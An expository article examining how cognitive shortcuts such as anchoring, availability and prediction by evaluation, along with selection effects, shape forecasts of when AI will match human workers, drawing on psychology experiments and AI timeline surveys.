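# How cognitive shortcuts distort forecasts of AI capabilities and their social effects

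## Why forecasts of AI invite mental shortcuts

A heuristic, or mental shortcut, is a simple procedure for answering a hard question using only part of the relevant information. People rely on heuristics constantly, mostly to good effect. Some heuristics also produce cognitive biases, which are errors that tend in one direction across people or questions, so averaging many people's answers does not remove them as it does random errors. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began cataloguing these shortcuts in the early 1970s, using questions about graduate students, letters of the alphabet and membership of the United Nations. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are an obvious place to look for the same errors, because there is no formula for making such forecasts and governments, firms and the public have to rely mostly on people's judgement.

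Take the question of when AI will be able to do an accountant's job. A full answer would need at least the following:

- A definition. Accountants keep books, prepare tax returns, audit, advise clients and sign statements for which they are liable. The forecaster has to say which of these count, how many errors are tolerable, and whether a person may check the work.
- A growth rate: how fast AI systems are improving at those tasks, and whether the pace will hold.
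- A link from tests to work. Developers measure AI systems on exams and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). A real firm has missing receipts and a client who does not answer e-mails. Someone has to estimate how well an exam score predicts performance in that firm.
- Costs. Running the system, checking its output and insuring against its mistakes all have a price, and the employer will compare the total with a salary.

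Hardly anyone has all of this information, yet most people can give a date within seconds. They seem to do it by answering easier questions, such as how impressive the latest system looked, whether a chatbot has ever got their own tax question wrong, whether accounting feels like the kind of thing computers do, or what year the last expert they read mentioned. These questions all have some bearing on the accountant question, so it is hard to notice that they have replaced it.

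### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick, in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), called this exchange attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question than the one asked without noticing. Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), explains how it works. A person wants to judge some target attribute, such as the number of years until AI can do accounting. Working that out takes effort, but a related attribute comes to mind quickly and easily. Kahneman lists several attributes that people register automatically, including similarity, surprisingness, how easily a memory surfaces, and whether a thing seems good or bad. The person then maps the strength of that impression onto the scale of the original question, so "very impressive" becomes "five years" and "fairly impressive" becomes "fifteen".

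Slower, deliberate reasoning could still catch the mistake, but it usually does not. To show how lax this checking is, Kahneman uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price of the ball that comes to mind at once is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Half of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong, though all of them could have checked the sum.

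The most direct evidence for substitution comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They wrote a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who is intelligent, tidy, rather mechanical in his writing and not much interested in other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A separate group of 69 estimated what share of all graduate students each field had. Then 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Their likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated shares. More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities and education, although humanities and education had about three times as many students by the estimates of the time.

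They did this even though they doubted the evidence. The experimenters had told them that the sketch came from projective personality tests taken in high school, and when asked how often such tests would let someone pick the right field, the psychology students gave a median of 23%. They knew that the sketch was weak evidence and roughly how large the fields were, but they used neither fact in their answers.

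One could object that respondents just understood the question in their own way, and Kahneman grants that this sometimes happens. When people judge which basketball team will win, their probabilities correlate 0.99 with their ratings of the teams' relative strength, and it is not unreasonable to hear a question about the likely winner as a question about strength. But he doubts that educated people take probability to mean similarity. The objection is stronger for AI than for Tom W., because a person who says that AI can already do accounting may mean only bookkeeping, and may be right about that.

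### Four shortcuts

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described three heuristics that recur throughout later research: availability, representativeness and anchoring. Other researchers subsequently added the affect heuristic.

Availability means judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea in *Availability*, noting that ease of recall generally correlates with real frequency, but other things also affect recall. In the best-known test, they asked people whether a consonant such as r or k appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said first. Both letters are more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words that start with r, like "road", than words with r in third place, like "car". Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) apply the idea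 to AI in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*. They argue that someone who has recently watched a film about killer robots may rate AI developments as more dangerous, and someone who has watched a film that flatters AI may rate them as less dangerous. They base this on general psychology and have not tested it on forecasts.

Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case or a plausible story. Kahneman and Tversky's engineers-and-lawyers experiment shows that people who judge this way give too little weight to base rates (how often outcomes of a given kind have occurred in comparable past cases). The researchers told 85 people that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches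 and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the engineer-heavy group should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the odds in the other group. The average estimates were 55% in the engineer-heavy group and 50% in the other. If 50% had been right for the group with few engineers, the engineer-heavy group should have said roughly 84%.

People given no sketch used the base rates correctly, answering 70% and 30%. A sketch written to contain nothing relevant to the man's profession moved the median to 50% in both groups. Early accounts described this as ignoring base rates. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that later reviews found people give base rates too little weight rather than none, and the small but statistically significant five-point gap in the original data already fits that milder description. The counterpart in AI would be a system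 that resembles an accountant because it writes a fluent audit memo. The neglected base rate would be the proportion of systems with equally fluent memos that turned out to be able to do the job.

Anchoring means starting from a number at hand and adjusting too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the effect. People also anchor on their own unfinished arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8, which is 40,320. Their median estimate was 2,250 when the product was written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 when it was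 written in ascending order.

Anchoring may also explain why people state ranges that are too narrow. In most of the studies reviewed in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, people asked for limits that should contain the true value 98% of the time missed it on about 30% of questions. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from a best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction. Someone who thinks "about 2035" for the accountant and then adds a couple of years on each side is doing the same. Strictly, though, anchoring is not attribute substitution. Kahneman excludes it because an anchor brings to mind a particular value of the quantity asked about and does not replace the question with another one.

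People using the affect heuristic judge the risks and benefits of something by how they feel about it. Kahneman thought it was probably the most important development in the study of heuristics for decades, and grouped it with availability and representativeness as a very general shortcut. He cites work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, who argued that a basic feeling of liking or dislike can replace judgements about matters as different as the cost-benefit ratio of a technology, the safe concentration of a chemical and the economic prospects of an industry. Similarly, a single feeling about AI could determine how a person judges both its dangers and its usefulness.

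### Which of these findings have held up

Many well-known results in social psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, so it matters which of these have survived. Anchoring has the best record. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), the report of the Many Labs project, describes an attempt to repeat 13 effects in 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants. Ten effects replicated consistently, including anchoring. Participants who first read that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet estimated its height at 11,800 feet on average, while those who read that it is lower than 45,500 feet estimated 34,500. (The true figure is about 29,000.) Both statements are true, so they are a milder manipulation than a number from a wheel of fortune.

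The evidence for the error in the letter study is solid, but the evidence that felt ease explains it is weaker. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records one repeat of the study, from 2016, which found the same error in about 2,900 participants, with an effect of half a standard deviation. Related experiments on ease of retrieval ask people to list either a few examples of something or many, on the theory that people who struggle to list many will conclude that the thing is rare. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can account for all 200 significant results in a meta-analysis of this effect, and adds that the only registered replication also came out against it. The source is a critic's blog, and its conclusion that the effect has no empirical support is a strong one. If it is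 even partly right, it matters for theory, because those experiments were meant to separate how *easily* examples come to mind from how *many* come to mind.

The Linda problem is the one well-tested finding on representativeness. People read about a politically active woman and rate her as more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the combination cannot be more likely than one of its parts. Cheng, Fong and colleagues found the effect again in a preregistered study with 1,032 participants, but it probably failed to replicate with a second profile, of a man called James. The experiments on Tom W. and on engineers and lawyers have been tested less in this way. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, approved a plan to repeat seven studies from the 1973 paper with 800 online participants. One reviewer of the plan wrote that the later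 literature justified some doubt about whether the findings would replicate.

### Predicting by evaluating

Several studies in that 1973 paper examine an error that Kahneman and Tversky called prediction by evaluation. Asked what will happen, a person judges how good the evidence looks and reports that judgement as the forecast. This error matters particularly for AI because AI forecasters often start from a test result.

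In one study, subjects read a counsellor's description of a college freshman in five adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "hard-working". Some evaluated the description by estimating what percentage of students would have a better one. Others predicted where the student would stand in the class at the end of the year. The predictions were as extreme as the evaluations, although they should have stayed closer to the middle because a year-end standing is far less certain than an impression of five adjectives. The average spread (standard deviation, SD) was 25.7 percentile points for evaluations and 24.0 for predictions, a difference that chance could easily explain. Paragraph-length reports gave the same result, with SDs of 22.2 and 21.4.

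Telling people that the evidence was unreliable made little difference to how widely their predictions varied. Three groups predicted the grade averages of ten students from identical percentile scores. The first group was told that the scores were percentiles of the grade average itself, so they only had to convert one scale into another. Their predictions had a standard deviation (SD) of 0.91 grade points. The second group was told that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which a person's results could vary greatly with mood and sleep. Their predictions had an SD of 0.87. The third group, who thought the scores measured sense of humour, made noticeably less extreme predictions, with an SD of 0.69, but these were still too extreme.

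Experts did it too. Officers on an Israeli army selection board predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates at officer school. They all knew of research that had found a correlation of only about 0.20 to 0.40 between such predictions and actual results. Yet the distribution of their predicted grades was almost the same as the real one, except that they predicted too few failures. They made predictions as if they could foresee the results perfectly.

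The statistical rule is that forecasts should move towards the average as the evidence gets weaker. For a straight-line relation between evidence and outcome:

predicted outcome = mean outcome + correlation × (SD of outcome ÷ SD of evidence) × (evidence − mean evidence)

Suppose that AI models average 50 points on some accounting test, with an SD of 10, and that they save the accountants who use them an average of 5 hours a week, with an SD of 2 hours. A new model scores 70, two SDs above average. Suppose also that the correlation between test score and usefulness at work is 0.4 (an invented figure, though it is the top of the range that the officers had for their own predictions). Then

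predicted hours saved = 5 + 0.4 × (2 ÷ 10) × (70 − 50) = 5 + 1.6 = 6.6

That is 0.8 SDs above average. A person who predicts by evaluation assumes that a model two SDs above average on the test will also be two SDs above average at work, and so predicts 9 hours. A model two SDs above average beats about 98% of models, while one 0.8 SDs above average beats about 79%. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the new model has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being as exceptional at work as it was on the test, and nearly a one-in-five chance of being less useful than the average model.

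Prediction by evaluation makes people too optimistic after a good result and too pessimistic after a bad one. A model that scores 30 should save about 3.4 hours, but someone who judges by the score alone will predict 1 hour and dismiss the model. Whether AI forecasts end up too early or too late overall depends on which results people see, and companies choose which demonstrations to show.

### Gigerenzer's objection

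The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that this research tradition gives shortcuts an undeserved bad reputation. In his view, a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment. Someone who has heard of Munich but not of Herne can guess correctly that Munich is the larger city, because people talk more about large cities. The same rule is useless for guessing which of the two is further from Berlin. Gigerenzer adds that ignoring information can improve a forecast when data are scarce and noisy, since an elaborate method will fit the noise. There is evidence that simple rules sometimes forecast better than careful judgement.

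He and his allies also question the experiments. "Probability" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and many errors shrink when the experimenter asks about frequencies ("how many of 100 such women?") instead of the chance of a single case. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig made this argument about the Linda problem, then joined Kahneman and Barbara Mellers in an experiment to settle the dispute. Cheng and colleagues repeated that experiment, and their results for Linda favoured Kahneman's side.

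Kahneman answered that illusions can disappear because people override an intuition when a rule they accept comes to mind early enough, and a question about frequencies helps bring the rule to mind. The two camps disagree less about the usefulness of heuristics than their tone suggests. *Judgment under Uncertainty* calls them "quite useful" in its opening paragraph. They disagree more deeply about whether naming a heuristic explains anything. Kahneman himself wrote that there is no finite list of attributes that people might substitute and no general theory of what makes a thought come to mind. Such explanations can therefore be abused, because after any mistaken AI forecast a critic can find some easier question that the forecaster might have answered instead. The Tom W. design avoids this by measuring the supposed substitute in a separate group of people before comparing it with the forecasts.

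The history of the field gives Gigerenzer some support. Lejarraga and Hertwig recall that a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments judged people to be decent intuitive statisticians, and that Tversky and Kahneman rejected this conclusion only seven years later. People presumably hadn't changed in that time, but the experiments differed. One difference, which Kahneman and Tversky noted in their 1973 paper, was that most earlier studies of prediction gave people many trials and showed them the outcomes, while their own subjects made a few predictions and never learned the outcomes. People who got feedback still broke the statistical rules, but their predictions as a whole came to resemble the real pattern of outcomes.

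### Why intuition gets little help from AI

Both camps can accept that the setting matters, and AI is a poor setting for intuition because feedback is rare and late. Kahneman observes that a chess master does not see the same board as a novice, and that experienced fire captains seldom choose between options because usually only one comes to mind. Such experts have made thousands of decisions and seen most of the results. A person who predicts in 2026 that AI will do accountants' work by 2045 will wait nineteen years for one result, and may make only a handful of such forecasts in a lifetime. Even prompt results would not be enough. *Judgment under Uncertainty* points out that people do not naturally group their predictions by confidence, so someone whose "90% certain" predictions came true half the time might never find out.

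AI also changes faster than people's experience of it. An accountant who stopped using a chatbot two years ago because it invented a tax rule may remember that system accurately, but it may no longer be available. The correlation between models' test scores and their performance at work can also become outdated. A correlation of 0.4 among last year's models may not hold for this year's, particularly once developers start training for the test. People also tend to underestimate growth at a constant percentage rate, so even a forecaster with up-to-date impressions may misjudge the pace of change.

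Definitions of advanced AI also vary. Davies and Roy-Stang use "artificial general intelligence" for a system whose abilities exceed those of the average human in nearly all domains. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet the first standard many years before the second. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same events but give different dates, or both claim afterwards to have been right, and neither learns much from the outcome. Even rewording a question without changing its logical meaning can shift the answers.

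Lastly, AI has few comparable cases. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that forecasters should consider how often similar attempts have succeeded when judging whether and when a milestone will arrive, and warn that neglecting this can lead them to overestimate or underestimate the difficulty. But it is unclear which attempts are similar to automating an accountant's job. Spreadsheets, tax software and the pocket calculator each took over part of it, and each gives a different base rate. The regression formula has the same problem, since it needs an average to pull the forecast towards. If a forecaster uses the average of all earlier AI systems, the forecast will lag behind a technology that is improving quickly. If she uses the recent trend, she has to decide which trend to use and how long it will last.

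## How to tell a shortcut from ignorance, chance or self-interest

Suppose a forecaster gave AI a 20% chance of passing an accounting exam within a year, and a system passed it. That single miss gives no reason to blame a mental shortcut rather than chance, ignorance or self-interest. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, and this may have been one of them. She may also have known too little about AI to do better, in which case she could just as easily have guessed too high. Or she may train accountants and not have wanted to frighten her students.

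Three kinds of evidence are more useful: contradictions between a person's answers, errors in the same direction across many questions with known outcomes, and experiments that change only one feature of a question.

### Contradictions, track records and experiments

A contradiction between forecasts can be found before the outcome is known. If someone gives AI a 40% chance of doing an accountant's job by 2030 and a 35% chance of doing it by 2035, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035. The contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong or whether the person expects AI too early or too late, and she may have misread a question. Consistency doesn't prove much either, since a person's probabilities can agree with one another and all be far too high.

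A track record can show the direction and size of a forecaster's errors. Suppose she gives median forecasts, values she thinks are equally likely to prove too high or too low. If the truth is higher on 45 of 50 unrelated questions, ignorance alone is a poor explanation, because it should produce errors on both sides. But the record does not show why her forecasts were too low. She may have anchored on last year's figures or wanted to sound sober, and either would produce the same pattern. Most AI questions with known outcomes also cover only a year or two, and someone who underestimates next year's test scores may still overestimate what AI will do by 2045.

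Experiments can establish causes. In the engineers-and-lawyers study, Kahneman and Tversky changed only the proportions of the two professions and found that the answers changed little. AI Impacts builds experiments into its surveys of AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, it sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents and gives other respondents different wordings. If two large random groups give different dates for what is logically the same event, differences in knowledge or self-interest cannot explain the gap, because both groups have about the same mix of people. Such an experiment can't show which wording produces the better forecast, or how strongly the same difference in wording affects forecasts outside the survey.

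A convincing case that a shortcut distorted a forecast therefore needs an experiment to establish the cause and a track record to show the direction of the error. Nobody yet has a track record for forecasts of dates decades away.

### Ten misses with one cause

Even a long track record can mislead when the questions depend on the same events. Suppose that a forecaster gives median forecasts for ten benchmark scores at the end of the year, and all ten prove too low. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of this is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which would strongly suggest bias. Now suppose that every score will beat its forecast if the laboratories find a better training method, and fall short if they do not. The chance that all ten forecasts prove too low is then about 1 in 2. All ten are also certain to err on the same side, so a critic who would have alleged bias in either direction is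 certain to find ten errors that seem to support the charge.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. If each error is the sum of two random amounts drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, one shared by all ten questions and one specific to the question, then any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. All ten forecasts are too low only if the shared amount is large enough to make every error positive, which means that, with its sign reversed, it is smaller than all ten individual amounts. The curve is symmetric, so the reversed amount and the ten individual ones are equally likely to be the smallest of the eleven, and the chance is 1 in 11. That is about 93 times the chance if the outcomes were independent, and few people would take ten low forecasts as proof that something other than chance was at work.

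The remedy is to count separate causes instead of separate questions, and to collect forecasts from several years, including some when progress was slow. Accurate forecasts call for the same caution. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research, but a few benchmarks from the same year are not independent trials.

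### The revision test

Another check looks for contradictions over time. A coherent forecaster's probability already includes what she expects to learn. Say that an accounting firm will publish the results of an AI trial next month, and that she thinks success and failure equally likely. If the trial succeeds, she will put the chance of AI doing accountants' work by 2035 at 60%; if it fails, at 20%. Her probability today should then be

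0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

If a forecaster says 30% today but expects her forecast to average 40% tomorrow, she should raise it to 40% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The rule applies to the probability that something happens by a fixed year. If she follows it, nobody should be able to predict the average direction of her revisions from what she already knows.

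Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a second test from the same property. The more a coherent person changes her mind, the more certain she must become, on average. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), where p is the probability, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. On average, the movement should equal the fall in uncertainty.

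In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and tracks the chance that both land heads. She starts at 25%, so her initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, she goes to 50%, and after the second toss to either 0% or 100%. Her movement is then (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, so her movement is 1/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

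In an earlier working paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts a lot for one event tended to do so for others, which suggests a habit rather than bad luck. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) combined an experiment with data from betting and financial markets, and found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If this holds for AI, product announcements will move forecasts back and forth too much, while a real breakthrough will move them too little at first, so further revisions in the same direction will follow.

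The revision test is easy to misapply, because a coherent forecaster may lower her probability eleven times in a year and raise it only once. Her probability that AI will do accountants' work by 2035 should fall slightly in each month without a breakthrough, because less time remains, and jump in the rare month that brings one. If she lowers it by one point eleven times and raises it by eleven points once, her revisions average zero. To find a predictable drift, a researcher has to average revisions over many questions, preferably ones that do not all depend on the same news. Comparing movement with certainty does not help much here. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one outcome.

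Forecasts stated as dates are harder still to judge. A forecaster might think that human-level AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any year. The chance that it has not arrived after 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so her median date is 20 years away. If it has not arrived a year later, her median date is still 20 years away, so she postpones it by a year every year. This looks foolish, but she has made no mistake in logic. Augenblick and Rabin prove a related result for expected values. If people report only the average outcome they expect, any sequence of revisions would be likely under some possible process. To say that a forecast moved too far, one also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was.

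### What happened to the dates

The most quoted series of AI dates comes from four AI Impacts surveys on when machines will outdo human workers at every task, a standard AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts combines each survey's answers into one forecast and reports the year in which that forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the sizes of the four surveys, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports all four dates.

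| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* says the timeline had shortened by about eight years since 2016. Six of those years were time that had passed, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier. It moved much more between 2022 and 2023.

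All three revisions brought the date forward, so each time the probability of HLMI by the previous median year rose above 50%. This is only weak evidence of the predictable drift that the revision test rules out, because if each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would bring the date forward one time in eight. The revisions also share causes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second survey and the third, and researchers who learned something from it were right to change their answers. The date moved another five years earlier in 2024, and the four dates fit equally well whether researchers had underreacted to ChatGPT, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler would predict, or had seen another year of better models.

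The samples also changed. Before 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues, and since then it has invited authors from six. If authors at the old venues expect HLMI around 2055 and authors at the new ones around 2040, adding the new group makes the median earlier even if nobody has changed their mind. Only 15% of the invited researchers responded in 2023, and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts found that people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia answered the 2023 survey at 84% of the usual rate and expected HLMI earlier, so a more representative sample would probably have given an earlier date. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

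The dates in the series also depend partly on how they are calculated. The report of the 2023 survey, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, fitted a smooth curve to the HLMI answers of 1,714 respondents before combining them, and it puts the 2022 date at 2060 instead of 2059. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers by taking medians instead. Changing the question's wording moves the dates far more than these differences in method.

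Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, updates its medians continuously and has two much-watched questions about general AI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to, among other things, pass a Turing test (persuade a judge that it is human), score at least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) recorded a median of 2036 for this question. The harder one also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions. Its median once moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Later copies of the pages, including one saved by the Longterm Wiki, show the medians moving both earlier and later.

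| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Between February 2025 and February 2026, the median forecast date for general AI moved nine months later. But twelve months had passed, so the expected wait shortened by three months, and a journalist could accurately have reported either change. Metaculus has the same problem of changing samples as AI Impacts, because forecasters join and leave. The easier question had 1,523 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 in 2026.

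Following named individuals removes that problem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots the published dates of about a dozen forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, and only one, Benjamin Todd, moved earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 then moved earlier again. These reversals count against a steady drift in one direction. However, the forecasters follow the same news and read each other, so their revisions are correlated. Their definitions also match only roughly. FutureSearch says that good forecasters should not be able to predict their next revision, but partly admits to feeling that it can.

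A better test would repeatedly ask the same people for the probability of the same event by the same year. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters, comes close. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes its eighth round, from April and May 2026. With several years of such answers, a researcher could average each person's revisions instead of comparing different groups of people.

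### The 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for psychological patterns in a much older record. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, the year by which AI was given a 50% chance of arriving if it stated one, and the median expert's estimate if it summarised several people's views. If someone dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

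The predictions varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between them were common, and seven fell after 2100. Such scatter is good evidence of ignorance but not of bias, so Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular claims about the direction of the errors.

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the Maes-Garreau law after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. If the law held, the predicted dates should bunch around the year of expected death, but only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of it on either side. If the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around expected death, about nine (17%) would fall in that ten-year window,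 so 12 is well within the range of chance. This counts against the law as Kelly stated it. Testing the looser claim that people prefer dates they will live to see would require a count of all the dates that fall before expected death.

The evidence gave more support to the other claim, that predictors always put AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. The usual explanation is self-interest. Twenty years is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important, and far enough away that nobody can prove her wrong during her career. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a prediction can have failed only if its date has passed, which excludes most long-range predictions.

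The cluster could have several causes, though. Twenty is a round number and might serve as an anchor. A person who believed in a constant 3.4% chance a year would also say twenty years, whether in 1960, 1985 or 2012. The dates alone don't show whether forecasters had a career motive, used a shortcut or held a coherent but unhelpful theory.

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, was a mistake. AI Impacts found that the two researchers had apparently confused a label for the method of prediction with a label for expertise. The public dataset recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction but not whether the person was an expert. One of the eight possible methods was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Sotala thought that this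 must have been the source of the error, and both accepted the correction.

"Expert authority" seems to have meant either an expert's opinion given without reasons or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Experts who gave reasons went into the other group. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Such duplicates made up only a little over 10% of the data, but both groups were mixed anyway, so it isn't surprising that they looked alike.

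Armstrong then re-sorted an edited version of the data by the predictors' actual occupations. Of the predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of this last group's predictions were for dates more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do seem to differ. Every group except the last still preferred dates 10 to 25 years away, and the correction does not affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law. It also doesn't show that experts predict AI dates well, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) still rated their judgement on this as poor.

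### Who forecasts and who gets heard

In the corrected figures, people who work on AGI expect it much sooner than others do. They may know more, but people who expect rapid progress in AI are also more likely to choose a career in it. Suppose a thousand students guess how many years away human-level AI is. Their guesses spread evenly from 10 to 70, and the true answer is 40, so as a group they have no bias. If only those who guessed less than 40 go into AI, the average guess in the field will be 25, which is 15 years too early, even though nobody has used a shortcut or changed their mind.

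AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds gaps in the MIRI data that are consistent with the selection of optimists. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI, and perhaps several more decades separated AI researchers from everybody else. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection effect, but concedes that it cannot rule out expertise as the explanation. A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), also lists the selection of optimists among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

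A researcher can test for selection bias by excluding the people suspected of causing it. Critics of AI Impacts' surveys have suggested that people worried about human extinction are more eager to take part and so inflate the estimates of risk. When AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given the long-term effects of AI little or no thought, their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. That is good evidence against the critics' explanation, but the test can't show whether optimists are more likely to enter the field, because everyone invited had already chosen it.

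A second filter affects which opinions get published. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has a more urgent reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century, who will probably write about something else. AI Impacts (2015) compared public statements with surveys and estimated that such filters make the dates predicted in public statements earlier by less than a decade.

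People who collect predictions can add to the problem. Kurzweil once bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI data included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't give a date. In another case, somebody had apparently asked a group whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The data listed those who chose the first answer as predicting 70 years, a figure the questioner had picked, and omitted everyone else. Press coverage is similarly selective. AI Impacts found that the HLMI dates have had far more coverage than the much later dates for the automation of all occupations.

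Critics of the AI companies usually turn first to money to explain the companies' forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says that Anthropic is the only AI company with an official date for AGI, as far as the author knows. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. A company that sells AI and needs investors gains if people believe this. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

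Commercial interest would produce that gap, but so would selection or inside knowledge. The people who found AI companies are presumably among the most optimistic about AI, and company heads see models before anyone else does. Comparing what company heads say in public with what they say in private, or with forecasts on which they stand to lose money, would help to separate these explanations. Former employees are another useful comparison, because they have much of the same knowledge but no longer draw a salary from the company, although some still own shares.

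## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

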